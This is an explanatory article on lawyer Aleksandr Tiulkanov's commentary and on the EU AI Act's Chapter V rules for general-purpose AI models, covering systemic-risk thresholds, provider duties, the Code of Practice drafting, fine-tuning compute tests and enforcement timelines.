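# Aleksandr Tiulkanov on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models

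## Who Tiulkanov is and what the Act says about general-purpose AI models

Aleksandr Tiulkanov is a lawyer and AI governance consultant in Strasbourg, France, who writes and teaches about the EU AI Act. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Most of these rules concern finished products that use AI, such as software for screening job applicants. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which companies can build into many products. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are the standard example.

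The European Parliament and the member states added Chapter V while negotiating the Act. The original proposal, published in April 2021 by the European Commission, the EU's executive, did not mention general-purpose AI, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Few people outside the field knew the term then. The chapter has its own vocabulary and its own supervisor, and it was attached to a law about products, so experience with the rest of the Act carries over to it only in part.

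### Career and publications

Tiulkanov began his career in Russia as a general commercial lawyer, negotiating transactions and sometimes litigating. He said on privacy consultant Debbie Reynolds's podcast, "The Data Diva" Talks Privacy, that he turned to technology law around 2015, when he began a second law degree at the University of Edinburgh. He knew of no AI-specific law anywhere at the time; data protection law came closest. He joined Deloitte Legal as the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, was approaching, and advised companies on collecting and combining data, including data for training AI models. He later drafted legislative proposals and steered working groups.

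In 2021 he moved from Moscow to Strasbourg to work for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. His title was Special Adviser on Digital Development, according to RegHorizon's *Aleksandr Tiulkanov*, a profile from his time in the post. The Council was then preparing to negotiate a treaty on AI. Tiulkanov gave policy advice to the secretariat but took no part in the negotiations, and on the podcast he described his work as "humble contributions". He then founded his own consultancy, Responsible Innovations, which advises public and private clients, mostly on the European rules.

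He told Reynolds that he had begun working on technical standards only the year before. European standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the committee responsible for AI standards is JTC 21, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021. Tiulkanov's profile on StandICT.eu, a site for European standards experts, is titled *Aleksandr Tiulkanov* and lists his contributions to two of the committee's drafts. prEN 18286 covers quality management under Article 17 of the Act, and prEN 18228 covers risk management under Article 9. Both articles apply to high-risk AI systems, meaning products in sensitive fields such as recruitment or medicine, so this experience is not directly relevant to Chapter V.

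In January 2023 he drew a flowchart, unrelated to the Act, for deciding whether ChatGPT is safe to use for a given task. UNESCO included it in a guide for universities, and Royal Roads University in Canada adopted it from that guide. In the version in Capilano University's *AI inaccuracy*, the first question is whether it matters if the output is true. If it does, the user needs the expertise to check it and must be willing to take responsibility for any errors they miss. Much of his later commentary is similarly practical.

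That commentary is scattered. Tiulkanov (also spelled Tyulkanov) has a newsletter and posts openly on Bluesky, where he often links to longer posts and short guides on LinkedIn. Recordings of his webinars are on Patreon, a subscription site, but the one on general-purpose models, from August 2025, is only for paying subscribers. His course on the Act requires registration. For its fifth run, in September 2025, he added the new Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they meet their duties. The open material is therefore mostly short remarks, and readers have to be careful about building a legal theory from them.

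### How he reads the Act

On the podcast, Tiulkanov stressed that the AI Act is a product safety law, which he thinks not everybody grasps at first. In such laws, the legislator sets the results a product must achieve, called essential requirements, and standards bodies work out technical ways to achieve them. Companies do not have to follow the standards, but those that do get a "presumption of conformity". Authorities then assume that the product meets the requirements, though this presumption can be overturned.

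Two of Tiulkanov's posts from April 2025 fit this approach. On 22 April, two days after publicly attacking a law firm's guide to the Act, he asked on Bluesky what it means for an AI system to be trustworthy. Drawing on ISO/IEC 22989:2022, an international standard on AI terminology, he answered that the system must meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. This definition is useful to an auditor, who can list the expectations and look for evidence on each. But the Act refers to trustworthy AI without defining it in Article 3, and Tiulkanov's choice of the ISO definition does not make it part of EU law. The definition also leaves open whose expectations count when stakeholders disagree. He partly addressed this on the podcast when discussing ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI in organisations. He described identifying the stakeholders and their requirements, then working out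 which of those requirements are also legal ones. Legal duties come first on such a list, but other expectations remain on it.

A week later, on 29 April, he announced a guide on LinkedIn to telling apart the substance and objectives of risk management, conformity assessment and fundamental rights impact assessment. The three are easy to confuse, since all of them can touch on people's rights. Under the Act they fall to different people at different times:

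- Risk management (Article 9) is continuous work by the provider of a high-risk system, across the system's whole life, on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
- Conformity assessment (Article 43) is the check, before the system goes on the market, that it meets the Act's requirements. Sometimes the provider may do it alone; sometimes an outside body must take part.
- A fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) falls to certain organisations that use a high-risk system, public bodies among them, before they first use it. It concerns the people whom that particular use will affect.

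None of the three is required of someone who only supplies a general-purpose model. Chapter V requires a separate risk assessment for the most capable models, which a reader who knows the Act mainly through its rules on high-risk systems could easily mistake for one of the three.

Tiulkanov also separates overlapping duties when he discusses the GDPR, which generally restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. Article 10(5) of the Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data, under certain conditions, to find and correct bias. Tiulkanov told Reynolds that he sees no conflict between the two laws, though many people do. In his reading, the GDPR is the baseline and the Act adds further conditions. He conceded that developers whose systems are not high-risk face a practical problem, because they cannot rely on Article 10(5) and have fewer legal grounds for the same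 work.

### Models and systems

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications, regardless of how the company puts it on the market. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release. It contains no number, but recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives a rough guide. A model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters (the values adjusted during training) and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale.

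According to Recital 97, an AI model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system, the working product. The European Commission applies this distinction to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. In its view, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and, because it usually has an interface, will itself be a system. The rules for models and the rules for systems then both matter.

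*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which Tiulkanov co-wrote with eight others, describes an agent built on another company's model as two regulatory objects, the model and the system. Chapter V of the Act governs the model and binds its provider, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The system's provider has separate duties, which are heavy if the system is high-risk. A company that provides both the model and the system has both sets of duties. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) makes finer distinctions, separating foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers.

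Nannini and colleagues call the Act's category broader than "foundation model", the technical term for a large model adaptable to many tasks, but in the next sentence they call the two largely synonymous, which is not quite consistent. This doesn't matter for most commercial language models, but whether an unusual model falls within the Act's category depends on the wording of Article 3(63).

### When a model counts as a systemic risk

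The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". This is large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, with significant effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

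Capabilities are hard to measure, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). High-impact capabilities are judged against the most advanced models, so that standard rises as models improve, but the compute threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it. Nannini and colleagues point out that this threshold is in the Act itself, whereas the figures in the Commission's later guidelines do not bind a court. Their shorthand for the class, models above 10^25 FLOP or designated by the Commission, is convenient but omits that exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption, which a provider can contest.

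Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after learning that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the two weeks can start before the model is finished. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk, but it must substantiate this. If the Commission is not persuaded, the model remains classified as one with systemic risk.

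The Commission can also designate a model that is below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The list also includes autonomy and access to tools, and Nannini and colleagues report that the AI Office has confirmed these factors can be decisive. A provider may ask for reassessment six months after designation at the earliest, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons.

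### What providers must do

Article 53 sets out the duties of all providers, and Article 55 adds four for providers of models with systemic risk. As adopted in 2024, these duties apply as follows.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building systems on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
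| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

The first two rows are separate sets of information for different readers. The technical documentation covers training, testing and evaluation results, and the provider gives it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Companies that build on the model receive other information to help them understand its capabilities and limits. Nannini and colleagues conflate the two when they write that the provider of an agent inherits a duty to obtain the Article 53 technical documentation. Article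 53 requires the model provider to supply information. Any duty to obtain it must come from the system provider's own obligations, such as risk management for a high-risk system.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the model's weights (the values learned in training) and information on its architecture and use. Exempt providers still have the copyright and training-summary duties because, according to Recital 104, publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what data went into it or whether the developer respected copyright.

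### The AI Office and codes of practice

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It receives documentation and incident reports and provides the template for the public training summary. Article 56 also requires it to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It may invite model providers and national authorities to take part, and independent experts, academics and civil society can support the work. According to Cullen International's *EU AI Act cheat sheet general purpose AI models* (2025), independent experts were to draw up the code for general-purpose models.

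A code is close to the voluntary standards Tiulkanov described on the podcast, but its legal effect is weaker. Article 53(4) lets a provider rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but only the standard brings the presumption of conformity. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.

The Act set short deadlines. Codes of practice had to be ready by 2 May 2025, and the duties for new models began on 2 August 2025. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Christakis, Pinto and Raj, 2025) reproduces a timeline with the same dates. Providers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

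## The drafting of the Code of Practice and Tiulkanov's comments, 2024 to July 2025

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models missed its deadline of 2 May 2025 by ten weeks. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, publishing three drafts before the final version. *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), puts the Code at the centre of "heated discussions". Tiulkanov took little part in those discussions on his public channels. During the same months, he attacked a law firm's guide to the Act and relayed the Commission's refusal to delay the rules.

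### How the Code was written

The AI Office appointed the thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern every provider. The other three dealt only with models that pose systemic risk. One of these covered how to identify and assess the risks, another how to reduce them by technical means, and the third how a company should organise itself to manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired the group on technical measures.

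The plenary, a much larger group than the experts, included companies, academics, civil society groups and rightsholders. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part, reported nearly 1,000 stakeholders in *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*, while Gil Gasiola gave more than 1,400 in *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The higher figure may include people who only answered the AI Office's earlier consultation. Participants could comment, but the chairs decided what to keep. Model companies also had a dedicated workshop, which fed into the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

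The chairs worked fast and left little time for comments. They published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and asked for comments by noon on 28 November. The second draft came out on 19 December, with comments due on 15 January 2025, so much of the reading time fell over Christmas. In their opening statement to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs called it a "work-in-progress" and explained that, in the short time since the first round of feedback, they had concentrated on clarifications and essential details.

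The third draft was due in the week of 17 February, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but it appeared only on 11 March. It had a tighter structure, with two commitments for all providers and sixteen more for providers of models with systemic risk. Participants had until 30 March to respond. The final text then missed its 2 May deadline, a delay that Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* attributes to substantive disagreements between stakeholders.

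The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply. It has three chapters:

- **Transparency.** The provider fills in a standard form describing its model, keeps it up to date, and supplies the relevant parts to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the authorities.
- **Copyright.** The provider adopts a copyright policy with certain minimum contents. Its web crawlers must respect machine-readable opt-outs, for example, and rightsholders must have somewhere to send complaints.
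- **Safety and security.** This is the longest chapter, and only providers of models with systemic risk need it. They write a framework that fixes in advance how much risk they will accept, test their models against it, and report the results to the AI Office.

*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) describes a baseline for all providers and a second set of requirements for the most capable models. A small company with an ordinary model can ignore most of the Code's text.

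The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the Code just before 2 August. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing by 30 July, according to a chronology in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, also included Amazon, IBM, Aleph Alpha and a number of small firms. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show by other means that it met the transparency and copyright duties.

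Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that all developers who don't sign must still show compliance with the Act by other measures.

### What Tiulkanov did during the drafting

Tiulkanov was not one of the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs. It is unclear whether he was among the many hundreds of other participants, but nothing he has said publicly suggests he was. His Bluesky profile lists his contributions to European standards and his earlier policy drafting for two countries, but doesn't mention the Code. On "The Data Diva" Talks Privacy Podcast, he described himself as an "independent expert" in the standards committee. The Commission uses the same term for the people who wrote the Code, but they and the standards committee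 are separate bodies.

There is also no openly accessible post by him on any of the three drafts. All three came out before April 2025, and his Bluesky posts from April to July do not mention them, the missed deadline or the publication of the final text. The Code first comes up in his posts on 6 August, when he announced that his course would cover it. BABL AI's *An Interview with Aleksandr Tiulkanov* (2024) dates from 16 December, three days before the second draft, and its published list of topics, which runs from conformity assessment to AI literacy, does not mention the Code either. He may well have said more on LinkedIn, where he publishes his longer pieces.

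He did post about how data protection law applies to training general-purpose models. On 16 April 2025 he warned that Meta would by default train its AI on what European users share on its platforms, except private messages, and linked to the forms for objecting. On 23 May he reported that a German court had allowed the training on the basis of "legitimate interest", one of the GDPR's grounds for using personal data. The Code's copyright chapter covers some of the same training data, but it protects authors and publishers, so a Facebook user who objects to Meta's plans has to rely on the GDPR.

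Tiulkanov's sharpest criticism that spring was of DLA Piper, one of the world's largest law firms. On 20 April he wrote on Bluesky that the firm's guide to the Act was "full of errors". He said the person who had posted the guide had deleted his "purely factual, non-personal comments" on it, so he published them separately as a public service, since the guide had "allegedly" already reached thousands of clients. Less than half an hour later he added that the poster had also deleted the original post and a repost carrying his critique, and that he had saved everything.

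The errors are listed on LinkedIn. His Bluesky posts do not include any of them, so the posts are not evidence that the guide was wrong about general-purpose models in particular. No public reply from the firm is known, and the only account of the deletions is his.

### Which risks every provider must assess

Article 56 of the Act leaves codes of practice to identify the types of systemic risk. The chairs therefore had to choose which ones every provider of a highly capable model must examine, regardless of its own view of them. Most of the safety chapter depends on this choice, because a provider sets limits, runs tests and reports to the AI Office only for the risks it has identified.

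The first draft listed six risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control over AI; manipulation; the use of models to automate AI research; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft kept discrimination but narrowed it to the illegal kind. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs cut the compulsory list to four: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Discrimination and privacy went into an appendix of risks that providers might consider.

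Civil society groups had been unhappy before that. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) complained that the first draft favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to fundamental rights that were already supported by evidence. This is a reasonable point about priorities, but the Act does not rank risks by how much evidence there is for them. Its definition of systemic risk covers negative effects that are "actual or reasonably foreseeable". A model that could help someone build a weapon may therefore count as a systemic risk before anyone has used a model that way.

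The case against the third draft was stronger. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT pointed to Recital 110, which includes harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy among its examples of systemic risk. CDT blamed the change on a narrow reading of the Act, under which a risk is systemic only if a model's high-impact capabilities cause it.

That narrow reading has support in the Act's text. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Biased software existed long before such models, and a small model can also reject job applicants unfairly. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, where much of this harm would occur. On this view, the safety chapter should cover only risks specific to the most capable models.

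But the same definition lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk may harm, and a risk can qualify because of the model's reach. If thousands of companies build on one model, they all inherit its biases, and rules about individual products don't address that very well. Recital 110 also lists bias and discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks, without suggesting that any of the examples are optional. A recital cannot override an article. Still, the Act's drafters evidently thought that discrimination could be a systemic risk, and an optional list seems hard to reconcile with that.

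In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), the civil-society participants warned that outside assessors would look only at the risks a provider had selected, and that future standards modelled on the Code would treat fundamental rights as background information. They also warned that providers could refuse to tell European developers about optional risks they had not selected. This last worry seems overstated, since Article 53 requires every provider to inform such developers of its model's capabilities and limitations, whichever risks it has selected.

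The chairs partly conceded to the critics in the final text. The compulsory list still has only the four risks from the third draft, but a provider must also follow a set process to look for other systemic risks from its model. Considering fundamental rights in that process is no longer optional, although the provider still decides for itself whether discrimination by its model is serious enough to count as a systemic risk.

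IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, Axel Voss, Michael McNamara and other members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected to weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk. Voss wrote that the group still thought the Code narrowed the scope of the Act. Tiulkanov has not openly taken a side.

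### Too much or too little

Rights groups thought the chairs had dropped things the Act required, but companies complained that the chairs had added requirements beyond the Act. The law firm Freshfields noted in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024) that the first draft introduced new obligations as well as specifying existing ones. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, still said in July 2025 that the Code "imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025).

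Taken literally, the claim about additions is correct. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, but does not specify who should carry it out, and Recital 114 allows internal or external testers. The final Code normally requires providers to bring in independent outside evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator is available. Article 53 requires a copyright policy, to which the Code adds a contact point for complaints and measures to keep the model from producing infringing output.

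Going beyond the Act does not necessarily make the Code illegitimate. The Act's duties are very general, and a code that only repeated them would help nobody. A company that dislikes the additions can decline to sign and show compliance by other means, as Meta chose to do. But the AI Office will probably have the Code in mind when it judges those other means, so a voluntary document can become the normal standard. Companies therefore had reason to fight over its wording even if they never meant to sign it.

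The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which had been a member of three of the four working groups, made the opposite complaint. It argued that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Its main example was that providers had to disclose only "contact details" to the public. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works with video, also thought the chairs had put easier implementation ahead of rights, and worried about people's ability to detect AI-generated content.

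CAIDP's word "spirit" is apt, because the Act requires only one of the documents listed in Article 53, the summary of training content, to be public. A code built on this article could hardly force companies to publish everything they document. The better argument for openness is that outside researchers might notice dangers in the most capable models that the company and a small supervisory office have missed. The final Code has providers publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The members of Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed other public transparency elements to be removed at the last minute.

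The two complaints conflict less than they seem to, because companies objected mostly to what they would have to do and whom they would have to give access, while CAIDP objected mostly to what the public would be able to read. The Code can require more of companies than the Act does and still give the public little to read. Tiulkanov has not publicly given an opinion on either complaint.

### The request for a pause

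A month before the duties began, the Code was still not final, and the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on which models the rules cover. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission in an open letter for a two-year "clock-stop", which would postpone both the rules for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, and those for general-purpose models. American companies were also pressing for delay, as Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* describes.

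The companies argued that they could not prepare for rules that were still unclear. For general-purpose models they had a fair point, because the guidance was so late. But the Act's dates had been public for a year, and the duties in Article 53 did not depend on a finished code. The Commission also could not suspend the law by itself. Moving the dates would have required the Parliament and the member states to pass an amendment in the very few weeks left.

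The Commission's spokesperson for technology, Thomas Regnier, answered the next day that "there is no grace period, there is no pause", because the deadlines were set in a legal text. Tiulkanov shared the answer with his followers that afternoon without comment. Three days earlier he had called American tech lobbyists "hysterical" for lamenting the loss of a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which suggests he had little patience with such campaigns, but he did not say whether Europe should wait.

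Regnier's own LinkedIn post, to which Tiulkanov linked, was more conciliatory than the quotation. Regnier began by writing that the Commission took industry's concerns "extremely seriously" and announced that a package of simplifications was in preparation. The Commission still refused to delay the Act, as the law firm King & Spalding told clients on 22 July in *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025). The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned.

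"No grace period" needs a qualification. A week later, AP's *EU unveils AI code of practice to help businesses comply* (2025) reported that the AI Office would not start enforcing these rules for at least a year. The Act itself had set that gap, so Regnier was right that nobody had moved a deadline. A provider that released a new model in August 2025 had to comply at once, but the Commission could not yet fine it for failing to.

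## Which models and companies are covered, and how the rules have applied since August 2025

Tiulkanov held a webinar on the duties for new general-purpose models on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after they began to apply. The September run of his course covered the Code of Practice and "AI-specific cybersecurity considerations". Providers of models with systemic risk and providers of high-risk systems both have cybersecurity duties, so it is unclear from that phrase which rules he meant. The International Association of Privacy Professionals accepted the course for 13 credits towards its certifications.

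His open posts from that summer and autumn do not discuss how to interpret the definition of a general-purpose model, the compute thresholds, fine-tuning or the AI Office's powers. For all four topics, companies mostly rely on guidelines that the Commission published on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began.

### What counts as a general-purpose model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a compute threshold, which the Act's definition lacks. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech), or turn text into images or video. Recital 98 gives a billion parameters as a rough guide, and training a model of that size on a large amount of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP.

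The criterion is only indicative. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both parts of it but falls outside the rules, because transcription is all it does well. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

Compute and size can also lead to different classifications, as two of the Commission's own examples show. One language model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the word fragments that such models process. Its training took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold, although the model has almost four times the parameters that recital 98 mentions. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and puts it above the threshold. Both results are defensible, since a small model can become quite capable with enough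 training. But the provider of the first model still faces some legal risk, because the recital is part of the Act, while the guidelines bind neither companies nor courts. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the law, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret it differently.

The Commission also explains who the provider is in less obvious cases. A website that only hosts someone else's model is not its provider. An employer that buys licences for its staff has no duties under Chapter V either, according to the Commission's FAQ. But a company that builds a foreign model into a product for the EU becomes the model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, and it then has to document a model it did not train.

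The guidelines define the open-source exemption narrowly. A model does not qualify if its licence allows only research use or requires a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. It also does not qualify if people can reach it only through the provider's own website and the site charges for access or shows them paid advertisements. Some models that their makers call open therefore need the full documentation.

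### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

Many companies take an existing model and train it further on their own data. Recital 97 says this can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider. The European Commission considers it one only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

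For a dense language model, in which every parameter works on every token, the Commission accepts a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter when the model processes a token, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24, FLOP. That is 63 times the figure for a general-purpose model but below 10^25, so the Act does not presume systemic risk. If a medical software company fine-tunes this model on 1 billion tokens of clinical text, it uses about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The company's limit is a third of the original compute, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 5,000 times what it used.

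The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so the test here depends on the amount of data. The company would have to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the original developer used. Hardly any company has that much clinical text.

The Commission first considered a much lower limit. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, a law firm's summary of the earlier plan, gives that limit as a third of the general-purpose threshold, which was also lower at the time. The versions compare as follows for the 70-billion-parameter model.

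| Test | Limit (FLOP) | Fine-tuning data needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier plan: a third of the general-purpose threshold at the time | about 3 × 10^21 | about 8 billion tokens |
| Final guidelines, original compute unknown: a third of 10^23 | about 3.3 × 10^22 | about 80 billion tokens |
| Final guidelines, original compute known: a third of that amount | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion tokens |

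The second row is a fallback for a company that cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. If the original model has systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^25 instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In the example, a company that fine-tuned on 100 billion tokens would count as a provider only because the developer had kept its figures secret. This seems hard on the company, because the Act requires developers to record their training compute for the authorities but does not list it among the information they must give companies that build on the model.

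A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have high-impact capabilities too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by another law firm, points out that fine-tuning on new data can change a model's biases and risks, yet if the modification falls below the limit, possibly nobody has to update the model's documentation. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. That exception is doubtful because the Commission wrote that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant, and rebranding does not change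 the model itself.

Fine-tuning on a small set of examples takes very little compute but can remove much of a model's safety training, which may change its systemic risk. The European Commission could still treat such a change as significant, because the one-third figure is only an indicator, but a company that checks only that figure would miss it. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach the limit today, and calls the test "primarily forward-looking".

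### The dispute over the 10^25 threshold

The same doubts about compute apply to the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold for presuming systemic risk, where more is at stake. The threshold counts the computation used to train a model, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. It also leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions after release.

Providers estimate the compute used to train their models themselves, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. They must include the compute used to generate training data that is not public, even for samples they later discard. But they may leave out the compute used to train a larger "parent" model when they distil it into a smaller one, which learns from the parent's output. A distilled model can therefore be much more capable than other models with the same declared compute.

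The European Commission concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It defends the measure on the grounds that compute combines model size and quantity of data in one number that companies can estimate fairly easily, and that it has found nothing more suitable so far. A company also plans its compute before a large training run, while it can only forecast test results until the model exists. This makes compute a reasonable trigger for notifying the Commission early, though a less convincing final measure of how dangerous a model is.

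Under the Act, a provider can contest the presumption that its model has systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. But contesting the presumption is not easy. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides, and the provider cannot argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still has a systemic risk that someone must manage.

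As the leading models improve, a provider whose model is only slightly above 10^25 FLOP should find it easier to show that the model is no longer among the most advanced. Before the duties began, one proposal was to raise the threshold to 10^26, on the ground that 10^25 had started to cover weaker models than the legislators intended. Those providers would then not have to make that case, but the Commission would have to identify more of the dangerous models itself, through designation.

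In May 2026 the European Commission's web page for providers, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, described the threshold as "currently under review". It is unconfirmed whether the review has since produced a new threshold.

CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, objected that AI agents work on their own across changing tasks, so much of the risk depends on how someone deploys them, and that they fit neatly into neither the Act's high-risk category nor its general-purpose one. A new number would not resolve this objection. CERRE wanted companies along the whole supply chain to share information and cooperate once a product is on the market. This is a good reason not to rely on model rules alone, but less of a reason to drop them, since a company that deploys an agent can seldom test the underlying model as thoroughly as its developer can.

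Tiulkanov has approached agents from the user's side. On 18 July 2025, the day the guidelines came out, he warned his followers against "thoughtless adoption of AI agents". He advised care when giving an agent access to a mailbox, for example, or to anything else. He did not connect this deployment advice to the threshold.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, the simplification package that its spokesperson had announced in July. The package was to amend several EU digital laws, with the changes to the AI Act in a separate proposal. In a post on 22 November, Tiulkanov explained that these changes had been "carved out" to fast-track them. The Commission needed to move quickly because it wanted to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. Tiulkanov did not say in the post whether he agreed with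 postponing them.

He had said on Debbie Reynolds's podcast that developers whose systems are not high-risk have fewer legal grounds for using sensitive data to correct bias. According to the European Commission's FAQ, one part of the proposal would let providers and deployers process such data for this purpose, with safeguards. Another part would put the AI Office in charge of overseeing AI systems built on general-purpose models, to avoid splitting the work among national authorities.

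The adopted law, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual content showing a person without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

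It did not delay enforcement of the general-purpose rules. The companies that had asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause on both sets of rules got a 16-month delay for stand-alone high-risk systems and none for models. As a result, model providers must already give information to the companies that build on their models, even though those building high-risk products won't need it for their own compliance until at least the end of 2027.

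### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year, the AI Office could advise providers and make requests of them, but could not compel them to act. The Commission promised to treat providers that had signed the Code as acting in good faith even if they did not yet fully comply. It expected providers that had not signed to explain their own methods, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and warned that these providers might receive more requests for information.

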